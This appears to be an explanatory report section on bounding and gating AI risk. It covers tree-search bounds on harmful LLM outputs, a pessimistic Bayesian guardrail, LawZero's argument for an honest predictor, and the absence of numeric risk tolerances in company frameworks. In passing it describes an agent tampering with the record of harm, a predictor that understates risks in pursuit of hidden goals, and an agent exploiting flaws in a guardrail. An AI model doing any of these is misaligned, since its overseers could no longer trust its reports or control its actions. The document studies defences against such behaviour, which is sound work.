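*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) computes bounds, rather than an estimate, on the probability that a model gives a harmful response to a single prompt. The possible responses form a tree, and the model's token probabilities give the probability of each branch. The algorithm searches the branches that look most likely to lead to harm. When it finds a harmful beginning, it adds that beginning's probability to a running total and stops exploring the branch. The total never exceeds the true probability of harm, however poorly the search works, because it includes only harmful responses the algorithm has found.

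They compared the tree search with ordinary sampling, giving each method a budget of 1,000 tokens. In one setting with the small open model Llama 3.2 3B, sampling found no harmful responses, which gave a lower bound of zero and an upper bound of 4.9% at 95% confidence. The tree search gave a lower bound of 0.6 in a million. The true probability could therefore be anywhere between 0.6 in a million and 4.9%, which differ by a factor of about 80,000.

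The lower bound is useful for showing that a model can produce harm, and the harmful responses found while computing it can help developers retrain the model. But a gate can't allow anything without an upper bound, which here still comes from counting harmless samples and so shrinks only as fast as the sample-size formula permits.

*BEAVER* (Suresh, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) also computes guaranteed bounds by exploring a model's possible outputs for a given prompt. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) instead predicts a lower bound on how many responses a model will generate before the first unsafe one.

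All these methods need a way to recognize a harmful output. Nazeri and colleagues mostly used lists of forbidden words, so a harmful answer that avoided those words would count as safe. None of the methods estimates what people and other systems do with the output, which also affects the risk of a catastrophe.

### Blocking on the most pessimistic plausible theory

A system can also reason about harms it has never observed, using theories about how the world works. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a guardrail that considers many such theories at once. Each theory starts with a prior weight. As data arrive, Bayes' rule raises the weights of theories that predicted the data well and lowers the others. To judge an action, the guardrail then takes these steps:

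1. Rank the theories by weight.
2. Keep each theory whose weight is at least a fraction *k* of the combined weight of itself and all the theories ranked above it.
3. Find the highest probability of harm that any remaining theory gives for the action.
4. Block the action if this probability exceeds a set limit.

Suppose there are three theories.

| Theory | Weight given the data | Probability that the action does harm |
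|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 1% |
| 2 | 25% | 3% |
| 3 | 5% | 40% |

With *k* = 0.03, the guardrail keeps all three theories and uses a risk of 40%, so it blocks the action if the limit is 5%. With *k* = 0.1, it drops the third theory, whose 5% weight is less than a tenth of the total. It then uses a risk of 3% and allows the action. The weighted average of all three theories is 3.45%, so a pessimistic rule that drops unlikely theories can give a lower risk estimate than averaging.

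Bengio and colleagues prove that if *k* is less than *δ* times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − *δ*,

$$P(\text{harm}\mid\text{true theory})\le\max_{i\in I_k}P(\text{harm}\mid\text{theory } i)$$

for every action at every time, where *I<sub>k</sub>* is the set of theories the guardrail keeps. If the three theories began with equal weights, a *k* of 0.03 would be small enough for 90% confidence.

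The proof uses a limit on how badly data can mislead a Bayesian. The reciprocal of the true theory's weight never rises on average, so the chance that it ever grows by a factor of 1/*δ* is at most *δ*. So with probability at least 1 − *δ*, the true theory's weight never falls below *δ* times its prior weight, which is more than *k*. In that case, since all the weights add up to 1, the guardrail always keeps the true theory, and the highest probability of harm among the theories it keeps is at least the true probability.

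The data don't have to be independent, and no harm needs to have occurred. But the true theory must be among those the system considers, and the system must compute the weights correctly. A guardrail for real agents would have to consider an enormous number of theories, each with a tiny prior weight, so *k* would have to be tiny too. Almost any theory that predicted harm could then block an action.

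The experiment shows this trade-off on a small scale. An agent chose repeatedly among ten options, each with ten yes-or-no features. A hidden rule, one of 1,024 possible, determined which features added to the average reward. If a reward exceeded a certain level, the bandit (the simulated slot machine) exploded and the episode ended, so seeking higher rewards made an explosion more likely. Each episode lasted up to 25 turns, and the researchers ran 10,000 episodes for each guardrail and limit.

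With *k* close to zero, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions but little reward. With *k* close to 1, it rarely blocked anything and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the weighted average, sometimes with fewer explosions and sometimes with more. Each rule had a prior weight of 1/1,024, so 90% confidence required *k* below about 0.0001. The guarantee therefore applied only when the guardrail was very cautious.

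At high values of *k*, the guardrail still overestimated the risk more often than the theorem required. But for actions with a true 50% chance of causing an explosion, it usually underestimated the risk. Most of the overestimates were for less dangerous actions, so the overall share of overestimates made the guardrail look safer than it was.

Even a guardrail that used the true rule allowed many explosions when its limit was 10%. A 10% risk on each of 25 turns gives a 93% chance of at least one explosion, so a limit for each action has to account for how many actions the agent will take.

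The paper also discusses an agent that tampers with the record of harm. The theories "harm occurred" and "the record shows harm" make the same predictions until the first tampering, so the data can't distinguish them. With a small enough *k*, the guardrail keeps both. If tampering counts as harm under the first theory, the guardrail can block the first attempt. Bengio and colleagues leave several problems open, including how to limit excessive caution, how to find the most pessimistic theory quickly, and how to stop an agent from learning to exploit errors in a neural network that approximates the calculation.

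### LawZero's argument for an honest predictor

A neural network that estimates risks might learn to understate them in pursuit of some other goal. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced a formal argument that a suitable training method makes this unlikely. LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio co-leads, calls the proposed system Scientist AI. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) presents the argument.

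The predictor would estimate the probability that a statement is true. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, meaning the probabilities that follow from a chosen prior and the training data by correct Bayesian reasoning. Two features of the training are meant to keep it honest:

- The training data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true". The predictor learns to explain why people make claims instead of imitating them, so it has less reason to adopt the goals that people express.
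- The training never rewards or selects a predictor for what happens after anyone uses its predictions. The paper calls this *consequence invariance*.

Separate code would carry out any actions. A guardrail based on the same predictor would withhold any output that raised the predicted risk of harm too much compared with giving no answer.

The central theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, one that would be too likely to cause a specified harm even behind the guardrail:

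$$P(\text{dangerous})\le C\times R$$

The paper groups all possible predictors by how well they score on the training objective. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, before training favors some predictors over others. *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If no group had more than one dangerous predictor in a billion, and training could multiply that share by at most a thousand, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

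The theorem is simple algebra, but showing that *C* and *R* are small is difficult. The paper argues that *R* is small because serious harm would require many coordinated underestimates. If a plan needed 20 separate wrong safety judgments, and a random predictor had an independent 10% chance of making each one, only one predictor in 10<sup>20</sup> would make them all. But a network that misjudges one dangerous command will probably misjudge similar ones, and if all 20 errors had the same cause, the share of predictors that make them all could be close to 10%. The paper argues that *C* is small because training has no direct signal favoring dangerous predictors, so any increase in their share would be accidental. Nobody has measured either number for a real system.

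The theorem's guarantee is also limited because it defines danger by the Bayesian posterior, not by what actually happens. Suppose a new kind of command destroys backups 30% of the time, but nothing in the training data suggests this, and the posterior risk is 0.01%. A predictor that reports 0.01% is honest, and allowing the command counts as safe under the theorem. Bengio and colleagues state that the argument doesn't cover honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. It also doesn't cover deliberate misuse, attacks through malicious inputs, or larger agents built around the predictor. The argument therefore concerns hidden goals in the predictor and doesn't establish that the predicted risks are right.

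One objection the paper answers is that a capable predictor might try to make the world easier to predict, like the predictors that steered doctors towards treatments with more certain outcomes. According to the paper, this would earn the predictor no reward, because each training run uses a fixed dataset and developers don't choose between versions by how they perform in use. Later outcomes can enter the data for a new run, but only as ordinary observations.

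Another objection is that the predictor might contain information about a danger that it doesn't report. The design would have it reason through explicit statements in ordinary language and give each one a probability, so a false conclusion would have to be consistent with the other statements. Bengio and colleagues concede that this solves only part of the problem, because a network could still contain information that its statements leave out.

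A third concern is that most text consists of claims, so the predictor might get little practice at judging what is true. Training would therefore require it to consider a claim's truth as one possible explanation for why someone made it. The paper treats the success of this method in unfamiliar subjects as an assumption to test.

Exact Bayesian calculation is also impossible at this scale. Bengio and colleagues reply that approximation errors call for safety margins and for withholding uncertain answers, but don't give the predictor an incentive to steer events. This reasonably answers the worry about hidden goals, but people using a gate that relies on the predicted risk still need to know how large the errors are.

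### Unbiased or deliberately pessimistic estimates

The gate in the earlier examples uses the best available estimate of the risk and gets its caution from a large loss for allowing harm, whereas the pessimistic guardrail raises the estimate itself. In the three-theory example, the action's average risk of 3.45% is below the gate's 5% threshold, so the gate would allow the action, but the guardrail with *k* = 0.03 would block it.

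Users with different losses can share unbiased estimates, which also make it easier to avoid adding caution twice. Suppose a predictor correctly gives groups A, B and C risks of 1%, 8% and 18%. If a cautious engineer triples every predicted risk, group A's rises to 3%, which is still below the 5% threshold, so no decision changes. If a cautious manager instead triples the loss from a harmful action to 60, the threshold falls to 1.7%, which is still above group A's correct risk of 1%, so again no decision changes. But if both make their adjustments without telling each other, group A's 3% is above the 1.7% threshold and the gate blocks all 10,000 actions. If the loss from harm is really 20, this raises the total loss from 5,200 to 10,000.

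Pessimism is also hard to define when both choices are risky. Installing an urgent security update might break a system, but blocking it might let an attacker in. Being pessimistic about only one of these risks would bias the decision against the option that carries it. In medicine, inflated estimates of heart risk made statins look more beneficial than they were.

The case for pessimistic estimates is strongest when a loss is irreversible. Supporters of unbiased estimates can give such a loss an enormous weight, but this lowers the risk threshold so far that nobody can check the predictions. If the threshold is one in 20 million, the decision may depend on whether the predicted risk is one in 10 million or one in 30 million, and nobody could tell from records which is right. An underestimate might also lead to harm that can't be undone, whereas a developer can relax a rule that proves too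 strict.

An unbiased estimate can be useless for a rare harm. Suppose the true risk is one in a million and a developer runs 10,000 tests. The share of tests that cause harm is an unbiased estimate of the risk, but about 99% of the time it would be zero, and a gate that used it would allow the action however terrible the harm. About 1% of the time it would be one in 10,000, which is 100 times too high. These errors would average out over many sets of tests, but the developer has only one set.

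Part of this disagreement comes from the two meanings of "unbiased" that arose with the optimizer's curse. For a fixed true risk, the share of tests that turn out harmful equals that risk on average. A Bayesian average is right on average given the evidence, if the prior is correct, and it already gives weight to bad possibilities. If the risk is equally likely to be one in a thousand or one in a million, the average is about one in 2,000, or about half the higher risk. A developer who took the midpoint on a logarithmic scale would get about one in 32,000 and seriously underestimate the expected harm.

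Parulekar and Liu found that the best method for estimating rare outputs depends on how heavily the score penalizes underestimates. When the penalties for errors in either direction were similar, their new method beat the earlier extrapolation method on two of three small models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the earlier method could do better because it tended to estimate too high. They conclude that people auditing for catastrophic risks may prefer methods that overestimate. Under the scoring rule they propose, though, someone who knew the true probability would still do best by reporting it, so their result does not justify inflating an estimate that is already as good as possible.

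The remaining disagreement is about how far to trust the weights on different possibilities. If the weights are right, using the average risk with the true losses gives the lowest expected loss, and further pessimism raises it. If the weights could be badly wrong, a bound that holds whenever the truth is among the possibilities offers more protection, but it also blocks many harmless actions. The earlier proof that acting on unbiased predictions is the best cautious rule assumes the averages are right. Nobody can check that assumption for a harm that has never happened, so the proof doesn't resolve the disagreement.

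A developer can at least avoid adding caution twice by reporting the average and the pessimistic bound separately. Whoever sets the threshold can then decide how cautious to be, knowing what each number includes.

### No stated limit to compare with

To act on either number, a company needs a limit to compare it with. It can set one by stating a risk tolerance, the highest probability of a given harm that it will accept.

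AI companies rarely do this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve developers' safety frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. None expressed a risk tolerance as a combination of severity and probability. Meta scored highest for setting a tolerance, at 22%.

Several companies described the harm without giving an acceptable probability. OpenAI's definition of severe harm covers thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. xAI gave a figure of more than 100 deaths or over a billion dollars in damage from certain kinds of misuse, but did not set a tolerance for losing control of an AI system. Google DeepMind explicitly set no acceptance criteria for risks from misaligned models and called its capability levels for them exploratory.

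The frameworks were no more precise about safeguards. None gave a measurable standard, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. OpenAI and Anthropic also included clauses letting them judge their safeguards partly by what competitors do, so their limits could change even if the risk stayed the same.

Stelling and colleagues assessed only the published frameworks, so companies may have internal limits that the scores don't reflect. They assessed Anthropic on its May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

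A developer that set a numerical limit on acceptable risk could work out how strong its evidence needs to be. Suppose a company accepted a one in 100,000 chance per year of a disaster that kills thousands, and its agents took a billion actions a year. The average risk per action would have to stay below one in 100 trillion. To show this with 90% confidence from a clean record alone, the company would need about 230 trillion harmless actions, or 230,000 years of use, so it would have to rely mainly on indirect evidence.
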